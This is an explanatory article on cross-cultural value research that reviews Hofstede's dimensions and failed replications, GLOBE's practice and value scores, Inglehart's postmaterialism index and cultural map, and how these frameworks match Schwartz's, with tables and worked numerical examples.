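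Suppose the team surveying A and B wants the midpoint of its scores to be 50, which is roughly what Luther and Brown did. The midpoint of 58 and −22 is 18, so C has to be 32, and the scores are 90 for A and 10 for B. Another team surveys A and a new country, D, whose sum is 78. The midpoint is 68, so C is −18, and the scores are 40 for A and 60 for D. People in Country A gave identical answers both times, yet their country scores 90 in one study and 40 in the other. A reader who compared B's 10 with D's 60 would see a gap of 50 points, when the real gap is 100.

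Because Country A took part in both studies, a reader could correct for this by shifting one study's scores until A's two results agree. Researchers who anchor a new study to Hofstede's table do the same with several countries, but they need enough countries in common and similar respondents in both studies. The *Dimension data matrix* on Hofstede's website keeps scores for Nepal and Sri Lanka apart from the main table because they cannot be integrated with confidence.

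Hofstede complained that even published studies ignored this. In 2013 he criticized Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa, who had surveyed 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They were surprised that their average scores differed from his for the Arab region, which came from 141 questionnaires that IBM employees filled in around 1970. Hofstede replied that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries but cannot be expected to reproduce the scores. For the same reason, the conditions of use on the *Values Survey Module* page require matched samples, alike in everything but culture, from at least two societies. They also forbid using the VSM to compare individuals.

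### What happened when others repeated the measurements

Adding a constant to every country's score does not change a correlation, so researchers can test Hofstede's claim about differences directly by checking whether countries hold roughly the same relative positions in a new survey as in his published scores.

Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, did this for three of the VSM 2013 scales. They used a survey of 22,863 people in 57 countries from 2019 and 2020, about four fifths of them students. They repeated the reliability analysis with only the 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, to make the national samples more alike. The last row of the table uses scores that Taras and colleagues pooled from replications carried out in the 2000s.

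| | Individualism | Power distance | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha across countries, everyone | 0.04 | −0.71 | 0.31 |
| Alpha across countries, young female students | 0.13 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with Hofstede's published scores | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with pooled replications | 0.41 | 0.14 | Not available |

The alphas are at country level, so they do not come from misusing the scales on individuals. A negative alpha means that a scale's items tended to move in opposite directions. Students with little work experience may not be best placed to answer questions about bosses, but the samples did capture other national differences. The students' scores for autonomy values (independence as opposed to obedience) correlated at 0.65 with those from the World Values Survey.

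Gerlach and Eriksson blame the revised questions, which differ a lot from the originals. They point out that the happiness item, which is the most similar to the older data on indulgence, also had the highest correlation with the published scores (0.40). But the revisions cannot fully explain the result for power distance. The question about subordinates who are afraid to contradict their boss closely resembles one of the three in the IBM index, yet it correlated at only 0.14 with the published scores.

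The original IBM scales were far more consistent, with alphas of 0.84 for power distance and 0.77 for individualism. But Hofstede had chosen their questions from a long questionnaire because the country averages correlated with each other, so a high alpha in the same data was almost inevitable. Paul Spector and colleagues had already found poor and sometimes negative alphas when they tested the 1994 version in 23 countries. Hofstede replied that poorly matched samples might be responsible, and that scales with well-established validity must also be reliable. Spector and Cary Cooper then controlled for the make-up of their samples, but the results did not improve.

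A bad questionnaire does not prove that a dimension is imaginary, since better questions might still reveal it. Minkov, by then one of Hofstede's co-authors, looked for such questions. For Minkov (2017), in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, he analysed existing data and a new survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. He kept two of the dimensions in altered form:

- Individualism versus collectivism was robust when he measured it with better questions. Power distance seemed to be one aspect of it rather than a separate dimension, which reverses Hofstede's decision to split the factor.
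- Long-term orientation became more coherent after he redefined it as flexibility versus monumentalism. East Asian societies are at the flexible end and Latin American and African ones at the other, and the scores predict national differences in educational achievement better than any other dimension.

The evidence did not support uncertainty avoidance or masculinity as dimensions. The items for uncertainty avoidance did not form a reliable scale, and the index did not predict how much people value job security or how xenophobic they are. Countries that gave more weight to "masculine" job goals also tended to give more weight to "feminine" ones, although they should give less if the two are opposite ends of one dimension. The masculinity index also did not predict gender egalitarianism or spending on foreign aid.

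In *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, Minkov and Kaasa (2021) used questions about work to address the objection that a dimension found among employees needs them. Their data on work goals and work-related stress came from the International Social Survey Programme, which had surveyed more than 50,000 people in nationally representative samples from 47 countries. Uncertainty avoidance and masculinity again lacked internal consistency, and the items meant to measure them were unrelated to Hofstede's indices. Minkov and Kaasa conclude that both are artefacts of the IBM data. Their version of individualism replicated almost perfectly, and flexibility versus monumentalism replicated well.

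Minkov had an interest in the success of his own revision, but he also had reasons to protect Hofstede's model, and a consultancy that promotes the model helped organize his survey. Only individualism has clearly survived from the original four dimensions, and it now has new questions and new scores. The case against the indulgence dimension is weaker, because Gerlach and Eriksson's result discredits the VSM scale, while the published indulgence scores came from the World Values Survey, which they recommend as the better source.

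### What defenders answer

Hofstede defended his scores mainly by arguing that they predict other things. In the essay for BBVA OpenMind, he writes that the 2001 edition of his book lists more than 400 significant correlations between the first five dimensions and outside data. Power distance, for example, correlates with income inequality, and individualism with how fast people walk. These correlations are evidence that the IBM scores contain information about countries. It is less clear that each score measures what its name suggests, because many national statistics rise and fall with wealth. The total is also hard to judge without knowing how many correlations were tested.

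Hofstede controlled for wealth in his own analyses. He argued that masculinity is easy to overlook because it is unrelated to wealth and often shows up only after such controls. He cited foreign aid as one of the strongest correlates of masculinity among rich countries, but Minkov found no such link.

Taras and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that earlier replications matched Hofstede's country differences fairly well, though less closely as time passed. Gerlach and Eriksson suspect that researchers whose results differed from his had more trouble publishing them, but nobody has measured the size of this effect.

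Hofstede's website still recommends all six dimensions for their validity and practical use. The Culture Factor, a consultancy formerly called Hofstede Insights, has accepted only part of Minkov's revision. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, in 2023 it replaced its individualism and long-term orientation scores with scores from his research. The United States no longer ranks near the top for individualism, and the Netherlands and Sweden now rank highest. The firm renamed masculinity "Motivation towards Achievement and Success" because some customers disliked the old term, but kept its scores. Researchers who download "Hofstede scores" should note the date, because a finding about American individualism may depend on it.

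### GLOBE asks every question twice

GLOBE stands for Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness. Robert House, a management scholar, conceived it in 1991 as a study of leadership and then widened it to include culture. He wanted to replicate and extend Hofstede's study. Between 1994 and 1997, about 170 collaborators surveyed some 17,000 managers in 951 local organizations, all in food processing, finance or telecommunications.

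His team turned Hofstede's five dimensions into seven by splitting collectivism and masculinity into two each, and added two new ones. Managers described their society on each of the nine dimensions as it is, which GLOBE calls practices, and as it should be, which it calls values, so each country received 18 scores. One pair of items on uncertainty avoidance covered whether the society spells out its requirements in detail so that citizens know what to do, and whether it should. For seven of the nine dimensions, the two sets of country scores correlated negatively.

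| GLOBE dimension | Subject of the questions | Correlation of practices with values |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance | Clear rules and orderliness | −0.62 |
| Institutional collectivism | Whether institutions favour collective interests | −0.61 |
| Power distance | Inequality of power | −0.43 |
| Future orientation | Planning ahead | −0.41 |
| Humane orientation | Concern for others | −0.32 |
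| Performance orientation | Encouragement of good performance | −0.28 |
| Assertiveness | Toughness and dominance | −0.26 |
| In-group collectivism | Ties within families and similar groups | 0.21 (not significant) |
| Gender egalitarianism | Equality of women and men | 0.32 |

Hofstede thinks the managers could not answer the questions about practices. To say whether their society plans ahead, they would have had to compare it with others, and few had the experience to do so. He thinks they instead criticized it for falling short of their ideals, so the practice scores actually measure values. He notes that the two positive correlations concern families and relations between men and women, which everyone knows at first hand.

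He also separates what people desire for themselves from what they think is desirable for everyone. The IBM questions mostly concerned personal desires, while GLOBE asked how society ought to be. The two could conflict in the IBM data. In countries where employees preferred a more directive boss, they were also more likely to agree that employees in industry should take a greater part in management's decisions. The same concern applies to Schwartz's worldwide ranking.

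The GLOBE editors, whom Hofstede quotes, were also puzzled by the negative correlations. They concluded that practices and values influence each other, and that the relationship is not linear and differs between dimensions. This explains little because it allows for almost any result. A simpler possibility is that people ask for more of what they lack. Managers in a country with unclear rules may accurately see that the rules are unclear and want clearer ones. The practice scores would then be accurate descriptions, and the value scores would show unmet needs rather than deep priorities. This fits Hofstede's observation that managers in richer countries were more likely to say that their society has clear rules and plans ahead, which may well be true.

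The dispute matters in practice because the two projects use the same names for different things. GLOBE's practice scores for power distance correlate at 0.57 with Hofstede's index, while its value scores are unrelated to that index. For uncertainty avoidance, GLOBE's value scores correlate at 0.35 with Hofstede's index and its practice scores at −0.62. If a researcher replaced Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores with GLOBE's practice scores, countries that had ranked high would tend to rank low.

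Hofstede went further and argued that the GLOBE researchers had rediscovered his model without noticing. He ran a factor analysis on GLOBE's 18 scores for each of 56 countries, found five factors that explained 76 percent of the variance, and compared them with his own indices in the 48 countries that both projects covered. The largest factor correlated at 0.75 with national wealth and at −0.66 with his power distance index. Other factors correlated at −0.58 with long-term orientation (in only 30 countries), 0.40 with individualism and −0.38 with uncertainty avoidance. He saw a resemblance to his model, but it is a distant one, since a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14 percent shared variance. Hofstede himself notes that none of these links involved the GLOBE dimensions derived from his corresponding ones.

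Hofstede's masculinity dimension was almost absent from the GLOBE data. Only eight of GLOBE's 78 items correlated significantly with his masculinity index, and about four would do so by chance. Hofstede blamed the questionnaire, which in his view hardly covered the subject, and a taboo among North American researchers. But Minkov and Kaasa's 47-country data included work goals like the ones Hofstede had used, and masculinity did not appear there either.

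## What does Inglehart's framework measure?

Inglehart wanted to explain political change, so he asked the general public what they wanted for their countries, whereas Hofstede and GLOBE surveyed people at work. He later also used answers about religion, morality and daily life. His framework has two parts. The older is a short index of political priorities, which he first used in 1970 and described in detail in a 1977 book. The newer is a pair of dimensions that he derived from the World Values Survey and developed further with fellow political scientist Christian Welzel. The index is now one of the ten indicators used to calculate those dimensions.

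### Materialists and postmaterialists

In the original index, an interviewer shows respondents four goals for their country and asks which is most important and which comes next:

- maintaining order in the nation
- giving people more say in important government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Inglehart treats order and stable prices as materialist goals because they concern physical and economic security, and the other two, more say in government and free speech, as postmaterialist. Respondents who pick both materialist goals are classed as materialists, and those who pick both postmaterialist goals as postmaterialists. Those who pick one of each are mixed, whichever they rank first. Four of the six possible pairs are mixed, so if people answered at random, two thirds would be mixed and a sixth would be each of the pure types.

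A longer version has 12 goals in three sets of four. *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research* (Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz, 2012) describes how to score it. A postmaterialist goal scores two points if the respondent ranks it first in its set and one point if second. The goal of more beautiful cities and countryside scores nothing because it is not a clear sign of postmaterialism, so the total runs from 0 to 8.

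Both versions force a choice, with the same drawbacks as Rokeach's ranking. A postmaterialist may still care a great deal about prices.

### Scarcity and socialisation

Inglehart explains the answers with two hypotheses. The first, the scarcity hypothesis, is that people attach most importance to needs they have not yet satisfied. He took the order of needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who thought people seek food and safety first and turn to belonging, esteem and self-fulfilment later. The second, the socialisation hypothesis, is that people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in. An economic boom therefore won't turn many 60-year-olds into postmaterialists. A society's values change mainly as generations that grew up in security replace those that did not.

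In 1970, Inglehart's theory implied a large gap in values between Europeans who remembered war and hunger and those born afterwards. His first test covered Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by 4 to 1 overall and by 14 to 1 in the oldest group, as he recalls in *Reshaping Human Motivations and Society, 1896–2014* (2016).

A single survey could not show that Inglehart was right, because young people might become more materialist as they age. If they did, each new generation would repeat the pattern, and the overall ratio of materialists to postmaterialists would stay roughly the same. Instead, postmaterialists had become the larger group by 2000. Inglehart's *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* also cites comparisons of rich and poor countries and analyses that follow people born in the same years.

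A weakness of the index is that the share of postmaterialists depends heavily on inflation and unemployment, as Beckers and colleagues point out. One of the four goals mentions rising prices, so people may choose it because prices are rising at the time. The scarcity hypothesis allows for such swings, but they are a poor guide to lasting values. None of the goals mentions jobs, so people who fear unemployment while prices are stable have no matching goal to choose. A shift between two surveys is therefore more convincing if the gaps between generations persist through good and bad years.

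The generational shift Inglehart found in Western Europe has since stalled. By 2016 he was reporting that younger people there were no longer substantially more postmaterialist than the generation just before them. This fits his theory if security there has stopped rising, as he thinks it has.

### Ten indicators and a map

Inglehart came to see postmaterialism as one part of a wider pattern. In the 1990 World Values Survey, people in countries with many postmaterialists also tended to be happier, more trusting and more tolerant of homosexuality. A second pattern centred on religion and authority. He reduced each pattern to five indicators. The table shortens the questions from *Inglehart’s values*, a list of the survey's wording. Its last column classifies the answers by the distinctions drawn at the start.

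| Dimension | Question | Answer that raises the score | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | How important is God in your life? | Not at all | Value |
| | Can abortion be justified? | Always | Attitude |
| | How proud are you of your nationality? | Not at all | Feeling |
| | Would greater respect for authority be good or bad? | Bad | Value |
| | Which qualities should children learn at home? | Independence and perseverance, not obedience and faith | Value |
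| Survival to self-expression | Which two of the four national goals matter most? | More say and free speech | Value |
| | How happy are you? | Very happy | State of mind |
| | Have you signed a petition, or might you? | Have done | Behaviour |
| | Can homosexuality be justified? | Always | Attitude |
| | Can most people be trusted? | Yes | Belief about others |

A country's score is a weighted sum of its averages on the indicators, with each average expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below the mean of all countries. The weights come from a factor analysis of the national averages.

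Suppose a country is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on postmaterialism, 0.4 on happiness, 1.0 on petitions and 1.4 on tolerance of homosexuality, and at the mean on trust. If these five indicators had equal weights and the others had none, the country's self-expression score would be the average of those five, 0.8. As with the VSM, a country's score can change when other countries join the analysis.

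People at the traditional pole emphasize religion, national pride, deference to authority and ties between parents and children, and they reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. People at the secular-rational pole have the opposite preferences. People at the survival pole put economic and physical security first and tend to distrust outsiders, while those at the self-expression pole prioritize individual freedom, participation and quality of life.

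The Inglehart–Welzel map plots societies from traditional to secular-rational values (bottom to top) and from survival to self-expression values (left to right). In an early version with 80 societies, Inglehart and Oyserman's *Individualism, Autonomy and Self-Expression* (2004) found every country with an income above $15,000 per head in the upper right region and every country below $2,000 in the lower left.

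To track change, Inglehart needed questions that the survey had asked in all four of its waves up to then, so his ten indicators are not the ten strongest. The statement that men make better political leaders than women correlates at 0.86 with the survival pole, but it was not available for every wave. The trust question was available for all four, although its correlation is only 0.56.

### Values or attitudes?

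Beckers and colleagues note that Inglehart and Welzel tie values to goals, much as Schwartz does. Only four of the ten indicators clearly fit that definition, and just one of those is on the survival to self-expression axis. Someone who says that you need to be very careful with others, for instance, may value trust highly but live in a city with a lot of fraud. Similarly, respondents to the happiness question report how happy they are, not how much happiness matters to them.

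In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel themselves use the phrase "modernization-linked attitudes" and argue that these attitudes are stable attributes of societies. That argument is a reasonable defence of the map as a description of countries. If trust, tolerance and happiness rise and fall together across nations, a researcher can use them as signs of a shared outlook without claiming that each is a value.

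Using Inglehart's self-expression scores to explain something else is circular if the questions behind them also measure that thing. Self-expression is higher in rich countries partly because people there say they are happier. A researcher who wants to show that self-expression values make people politically active should first remove the question about petitions, which measures political activity. Only people who have not signed a petition and would not sign one are at the survival pole, so the question partly allows for people under a dictatorship who might sign but have no safe way to. Even so, someone who has lived with censorship may answer "never" out of caution.

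### How security is supposed to move societies

Karl Marx and later modernisation theorists expected economic development to change how people think, while Max Weber stressed the lasting influence of religion. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, accept both ideas and add that the direction of change depends on the stage of development.

The first stage is industrialisation. Inglehart and Welzel link the decline of religious authority to the move from farming, which depends on weather people can't control, to factory work, which depends on machines. Industrialisation moves a society towards secular-rational values, but not necessarily towards freedom, since industrial societies also produced fascism and communism. In the second stage, most people work in services and with information, and many take survival for granted. They have more money, education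 and contacts, so they depend less on any one group and place more weight on choosing how to live. This moves the society towards self-expression.

National differences fit the two stages fairly well. Inglehart and Oyserman report that secular-rational scores correlate at 0.65 with the share of industrial workers and at −0.49 with the share of agricultural workers. Self-expression scores correlate at 0.72 with the share of workers in services. Historically Protestant, Orthodox, Islamic and Confucian countries also form separate zones on the map, and these zones remain after researchers control for economic development.

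Inglehart and Welzel connect self-expression to democracy in what they call the human development sequence. Economic resources let people act on their own choices, self-expression values make them want to, and democratic rights entitle them to. In *Cultural Evolution*, Inglehart argues that the influence runs mainly from values to democracy. His evidence is that self-expression values had spread in several authoritarian countries before the wave of democratization around 1990, and that those countries moved quickly to democracy once the threat of Soviet intervention was gone. The end of that threat was obviously also a cause, so values can explain at most why some countries made better use of the opportunity than others.

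Comparisons between countries at one time cannot show that development changes values, because both may go back to older differences. Changes over time are a better test, and their results are mixed:

- Inglehart and Oyserman found that most prosperous countries moved towards self-expression between 1981 and 2000, while low-income countries did not.
- Li and Bond (2010), in *Value change*, found no consistent relationship between changes in a country's Human Development Index and changes in its citizens' secularism. In some periods only countries that were already fairly secular became more so.
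- *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) compared 76 national cultures from 1981 to 2022, using answers from 406,185 people. Values of tolerance and self-expression diverged more sharply than any others, above all between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

The second result is weaker evidence against Inglehart than it appears, because he expects values to follow security with a delay of a generation, so development in one decade should not have its full effect in the same decade. The third rules out the idea that all countries are moving together towards Western values. Inglehart did not claim this, since he expected only societies with growing security to move. But his theory does predict a shift in several Asian countries, which have grown much richer since 1981.

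He also thinks the movement can reverse. When people feel less secure, they support strong leaders, conform more and reject outsiders, a response he calls the Authoritarian Reflex. He used it to explain the rise of Donald Trump and of France's National Front in societies that were richer than ever, and blamed growing inequality for the insecurity. This may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to test. If insecurity can grow while a country gets richer, researchers need to measure security separately from both wealth and values. Otherwise they could explain a change in values in either direction after the fact.

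### From self-expression to emancipative values

Welzel later rebuilt the self-expression dimension, because he thought its central element was a desire for freedom and equal opportunities. He eventually called the result emancipative values. Beckers and colleagues describe a version from 2010 with three parts:

- Moral tolerance: whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified.
- Autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience and faith.
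- Gender equality: whether men make better political leaders, and similar questions.

The full index, which Welzel published in 2013, has a fourth part about people's say in public affairs. That part draws on postmaterialist goals such as free speech.

Welzel's index of emancipative values leaves out the questions on happiness, trust and petitions, so researchers can relate it to well-being or political activity without the same question appearing in both measures. Welzel also took questions from both of Inglehart's axes, including those on abortion and obedience, which had belonged to the traditional pole. He therefore treats value change as movement along one dimension instead of Inglehart's two.

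His revision does not settle whether these are values or attitudes, and it gives more weight to opinions about sexuality and gender roles. Some of the questions work better for comparing countries than for comparing people within one. Beckers and colleagues replaced the gender questions in their German survey because they expected nearly everyone to give the same answers.

### What the 70 and 81 percent figures cover

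The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) presents human belief systems as reducible to Inglehart's two dimensions. Writers who make this claim often add that the dimensions explain more than 70 percent of cross-national variance, but that figure applies only to the national averages of the ten indicators.

Inglehart chose the ten indicators to represent patterns he had already found in a larger set of questions, so two factors were likely to account for a large share of the variance. Two factors would account for at least 20 percent of the variance in ten indicators even if the indicators were unrelated. The stronger evidence for the two dimensions is that they appeared again in the 1995–1998 surveys, which added 23 countries.

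Li and Bond extracted only one dimension from Inglehart's items and called it secularism. In related work on the same surveys, they explained that they dropped the items on abortion, homosexuality, petitions, trust and happiness because these are norms, intentions, attitudes or self-assessments. They then analysed the remaining five items at the individual level and found a single factor, which accounted for 29 to 37 percent of the variance, depending on the survey wave.

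This is a fair objection to calling all ten indicators values, but it is weak evidence against a second dimension. Li and Bond dropped five items, four of which belong to the survival versus self-expression axis, so postmaterialism was the only indicator left for that axis. A factor needs several related items, so the axis had almost no chance of appearing.

Inglehart himself later emphasized a single factor. In *Global Cultural Patterns* (2018), he describes an "Individualism/Autonomy/Self-expression super-dimension", on which secure societies rank high. It accounts for 81 percent of the variation between countries in its central variables. The name refers to Hofstede's individualism scores, Schwartz's autonomy scores and Inglehart's own self-expression scores. Inglehart and Oyserman had already combined these scores in 2004, when one factor accounted for 78 percent of the variation.

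The size of that share follows almost directly from how similar the three scores are. Their average correlation in 2004 was 0.66, and if three scores all correlate at 0.66, a single factor accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.66) / 3, or about 77 percent. Inglehart's traditional to secular-rational scores were not among the three, so this analysis couldn't show whether that dimension is needed. The figures therefore answer different questions:

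| Share of variance | Number of factors | What the researchers analysed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | 2 | Ten selected indicators | Country |
| Just over half | 2 | More than twenty variables | Country |
| 29–37% | 1 | Five of the ten indicators | Individual |
| 78%, later 81% | 1 | National scores from three frameworks | Country |

On Inglehart's map, poor countries are at the lower left and rich ones at the upper right, so a single axis along that diagonal would capture much of what economic development predicts. But it would hide the difference between two groups of countries that are far from the diagonal. Russia and other ex-communist countries tend to be secular while emphasizing survival, and many Latin American countries are religious but place more weight on self-expression. Both groups would get similar scores near the middle of the single axis.

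## Which dimensions of one framework match those of another?

The clearest match is between Hofstede's individualism, Schwartz's autonomy and Inglehart's self-expression, which Inglehart groups into one super-dimension. Inglehart and Oyserman found that any two of these correlate at between 0.62 and 0.70 across countries. The other dimensions are harder to pair. To match convincingly, two dimensions need similar definitions and similar country rankings, and each should also correlate more strongly with the other than with the remaining dimensions of the other's framework. Otherwise both may only reflect national wealth, which is related to many of the dimensions.

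### Individualism and autonomy

Schwartz's dimension of autonomy versus embeddedness and Hofstede's dimension of individualism versus collectivism both concern how independent people are of their groups. In *Mapping and interpreting cultural differences around the world* (2004), Schwartz accepted that the two overlap to some degree. He added that his dimension also contrasts openness to change with keeping things as they are, while Hofstede's does not.

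*Hofstede and Schwartz's models for classifying individualism at the cultural level* (Gouveia and Ros, 2000) summarizes Schwartz's broader doubts about the contrast between individualism and collectivism. Some values, such as security, serve both the person and the group. Others, such as social justice, serve people in general, including strangers, whom collectivists may care little about. Values such as pleasure and independent thought can serve a person without harming any group.

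In 1994 Schwartz correlated Hofstede's scores with his own, separately for his samples of teachers and students. Individualism correlated with autonomy at 0.54 among the teachers and 0.81 among the students. Its correlations with embeddedness, which Schwartz then called conservatism, were −0.56 and −0.66. Individualism also correlated with egalitarianism (0.51 and 0.45), so it overlaps with two of Schwartz's three dimensions.

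These correlations are imprecise because Gouveia and Ros found only 20 countries with scores in both original datasets. A correlation of 0.54 across 20 countries is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. In their own table of scores, individualism and autonomy correlate at about 0.49. The table below shows six of the countries, with each one's rank among the 20 in brackets.

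| Country | Individualism | Autonomy | Embeddedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 (1) | 3.93 (10) | 3.90 (9) |
| Australia | 90 (2) | 3.81 (13) | 4.06 (5) |
| Switzerland | 68 (7) | 4.79 (1) | 3.25 (20) |
| Spain | 51 (11) | 4.44 (3) | 3.42 (17) |
| Portugal | 27 (17) | 3.83 (12) | 3.36 (18) |
| Singapore | 20 (20) | 3.36 (20) | 4.38 (1) |

Hofstede's and Schwartz's scores agree for Singapore but not for Australia and Portugal. Australia and Portugal are 63 points apart on Hofstede's individualism but almost equal on Schwartz's autonomy, and Australia scores higher on embeddedness. The timing of the surveys may explain part of this, since Spain and Portugal were dictatorships when IBM ran its surveys and democracies when Schwartz ran his. Timing is less likely to explain the results for Australia or the United States. Gouveia and Ros cite earlier work in which Western Europeans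 combined autonomy with concern for others, whereas Americans combined it with pleasure and success but also with security and social order. Hofstede's single score cannot separate these two kinds of individualism.

### Power distance, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance

Hofstede's power distance and Schwartz's hierarchy both concern whether people accept unequal power as legitimate, but they differ in why people accept it. Hofstede's index includes employees' fear of contradicting the boss, whereas in Schwartz's account, people in a hierarchical culture may accept their roles without fear.

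But power distance also correlates strongly with Schwartz's other dimensions. In the 1994 comparison it correlated with autonomy at −0.47 among teachers and −0.79 among students, and with embeddedness at 0.45 and 0.70. These correlations are nearly as strong as those for individualism, which is supposed to match autonomy. This is probably because Hofstede split one factor to get power distance and individualism, and the two still correlated at −0.70 and −0.75 in Schwartz's samples. Inglehart and Oyserman similarly found that power distance correlates at −0.72 with the dimension that combines individualism, autonomy and self-expression. The case for pairing power distance with hierarchy therefore depends more on their definitions than on the data.

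Hofstede's masculinity and Schwartz's mastery both emphasize ambition and assertiveness. Their opposite poles, femininity and harmony, are less alike. Femininity in the IBM data meant good relations with managers and colleagues, while harmony mainly means fitting into nature and the world as it is. Schwartz assigns concern for other people to egalitarianism, so femininity overlaps with both harmony and egalitarianism. Later surveys have also failed to reproduce the masculinity–femininity dimension.

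Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance has no obvious match in Schwartz's framework, possibly because Schwartz connects uncertainty with several values. In his theory of individual values, tradition and security both preserve arrangements that make life predictable, while security and power help people overcome uncertainty by controlling relationships and resources. When he compares countries, tradition and security fall mainly under embeddedness, and power falls under hierarchy. A wish to avoid uncertainty could therefore raise a country's score on either dimension.

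Kaasa (2021), in *Merging Hofstede, Schwartz, and Inglehart into a Single System*, reviewed the studies that had compared the frameworks empirically, including those by Steenkamp; Smith, Peterson and Schwartz; and Basabe and Ros. When more than one study had examined the same pair of dimensions, they agreed on whether the two were related and in which direction. Kaasa concludes that these studies support the usual pairings.

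She counted any correlation stronger than 0.3 as a relationship, which is a lenient standard. Two dimensions that correlate at 0.3 share only 9 percent of their variance, and in a sample of 20 countries, two unrelated dimensions would correlate that strongly about one time in five. The studies therefore agree that the dimensions are related, but not that they are interchangeable.

In the table, pairs of numbers give the correlation for teachers first and for students second.

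| Dimension | Nearest partner in Schwartz's framework | Shared idea | Main difference | Country-level evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism (Hofstede) | Autonomy vs embeddedness | Independence from the group | Only Schwartz includes openness to change | 0.54 and 0.81 with autonomy; −0.56 and −0.66 with embeddedness |
| Power distance (Hofstede) | Hierarchy vs egalitarianism | Acceptance of unequal power | Only Hofstede includes fear of the boss | Kaasa's review supports the match, but −0.47 and −0.79 with autonomy |
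| Masculinity (Hofstede) | Mastery vs harmony | Ambition and assertiveness | Femininity concerns people, harmony mainly nature | Kaasa's review supports the match |
| Uncertainty avoidance (Hofstede) | None agreed | Possibly security and order | Only Hofstede includes stress at work | No established match |
| Self-expression (Inglehart) | Autonomy vs embeddedness | Room for personal choice | Only Inglehart includes happiness and trust | Between 0.62 and 0.70 |

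### Turning Inglehart's map towards Schwartz's

Inglehart's two dimensions might match Schwartz's better than these correlations suggest, if the two frameworks arrange countries similarly but their axes point in different directions. Dobewall and Strack (2014), in *Relationship of Inglehart's and Schwartz's value dimensions revisited*, tested this by rotating Inglehart's map. They used data from 46,444 people in 47 countries who had responded to both Inglehart's ten indicators and ten short portraits, one for each of Schwartz's values, in the World Values Survey of 2005 to 2008.

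After a clockwise rotation of 27 degrees, Inglehart's self-expression axis correlated at 0.82 with Schwartz's autonomy versus embeddedness axis. Inglehart's traditional versus secular-rational axis had a near-zero correlation with Schwartz's axis of hierarchy and mastery versus egalitarianism and harmony, before and after the rotation. The two maps therefore share only one dimension.

Each country's new scores are weighted sums of its old ones:

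new first score = 0.89 × self-expression + 0.45 × secular-rational

new second score = 0.89 × secular-rational − 0.45 × self-expression

The weights are the cosine and sine of 27 degrees. Here are three invented countries:

| | Self-expression | Secular-rational | New first score | New second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country E | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.24 | −0.02 |
| Country F | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.21 | 1.79 |
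| Country G | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.33 | −1.80 |

Country E is high on both of Inglehart's axes, so after the rotation nearly all of its distance from the centre lies along the first axis. *Human values and subjective well-being* (Dobewall, 2013) reports a similar shift for Norway and Sweden, which kept their leading positions on the first axis and moved closer to the middle of the second. Country F is even more secular than E, but it is slightly below average on the first axis because of its emphasis on survival. Country G has the same self-expression score as E but is more traditional, which places it well below E on the first axis. E and F are about 3.04 apart on both the original and rotated maps.

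The new first axis is the one that matches autonomy, so autonomous countries tend to be both self-expressive and secular-rational. Dobewall goes further and suggests that people need both kinds of values to be autonomous, but the rotation does not support this requirement. The new score is a weighted sum in which self-expression counts for about twice as much as secular-rational values, so a high value on one axis can make up for a low value on the other. A country with 2.5 on self-expression and 0 on secular-rational values would score 2.23, almost the same as Country E.

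Part of the improvement may also be unrelated to rotation. Schwartz had earlier found a 41 percent overlap between autonomy and self-expression, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64, but his respondents were different people from Inglehart's. Rudnev (2011), in *Comparison of the Predictive Power and Predictability of the Inglehart and Schwartz*, used the same survey wave as Dobewall and Strack but did not rotate the axes. He averaged Schwartz's individual-level scores within each of 46 countries and obtained the correlations in the first two columns below. The last two columns show the correlations these imply after a 27-degree rotation, if Inglehart's axes are uncorrelated and countries are spread equally along both.

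| | Self-expression | Secular-rational | Rotated first axis | Rotated second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change vs conservation | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Self-transcendence vs self-enhancement | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

Openness versus conservation, the individual-level counterpart of autonomy versus embeddedness, correlated with self-expression at 0.73 before rotation. Asking the same people both sets of questions may therefore account for about half of the rise from 0.64 to 0.82.

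Rudnev's second row helps explain why only one pair of axes matched. Self-transcendence is strongly related to self-expression, so Inglehart's map contains information about it. But both of Schwartz's dimensions align with self-expression, and neither aligns with the map's other axis. National wealth may be the reason, since both of Rudnev's Schwartz averages correlated with income per head at just over 0.6.

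The short questionnaire is a limitation. Its only portrait for universalism covers nature but not tolerance or justice. Rudnev's averages for the two dimensions correlated at only 0.70 and 0.64 with scores from the longer SVS across 33 countries. Still, the scale correlated at 0.65 with self-expression, so poor measurement alone is unlikely to have hidden a strong link with the remaining axis.

The overlap was much smaller among individuals. Even at the best rotation, 45 degrees, Schwartz's openness versus conservation correlated with the resulting diagonal at only 0.24, which is about 6 percent shared variance. Dobewall took this as a reason to keep both theories.

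### Putting both sets of items on one map

A rotation compares dimensions already built from the survey questions, so it cannot show which questions cause a match or a mismatch. In *Common and Unique Features of Schwartz’s and Inglehart’s Value Theories*, Dobewall and Rudnev (2014) therefore used multidimensional scaling to place Inglehart's ten items and Schwartz's ten on a single map. To correct for differences in how people use rating scales, they controlled for each person's average rating of the Schwartz items and for an index of how people tend to answer surveys.

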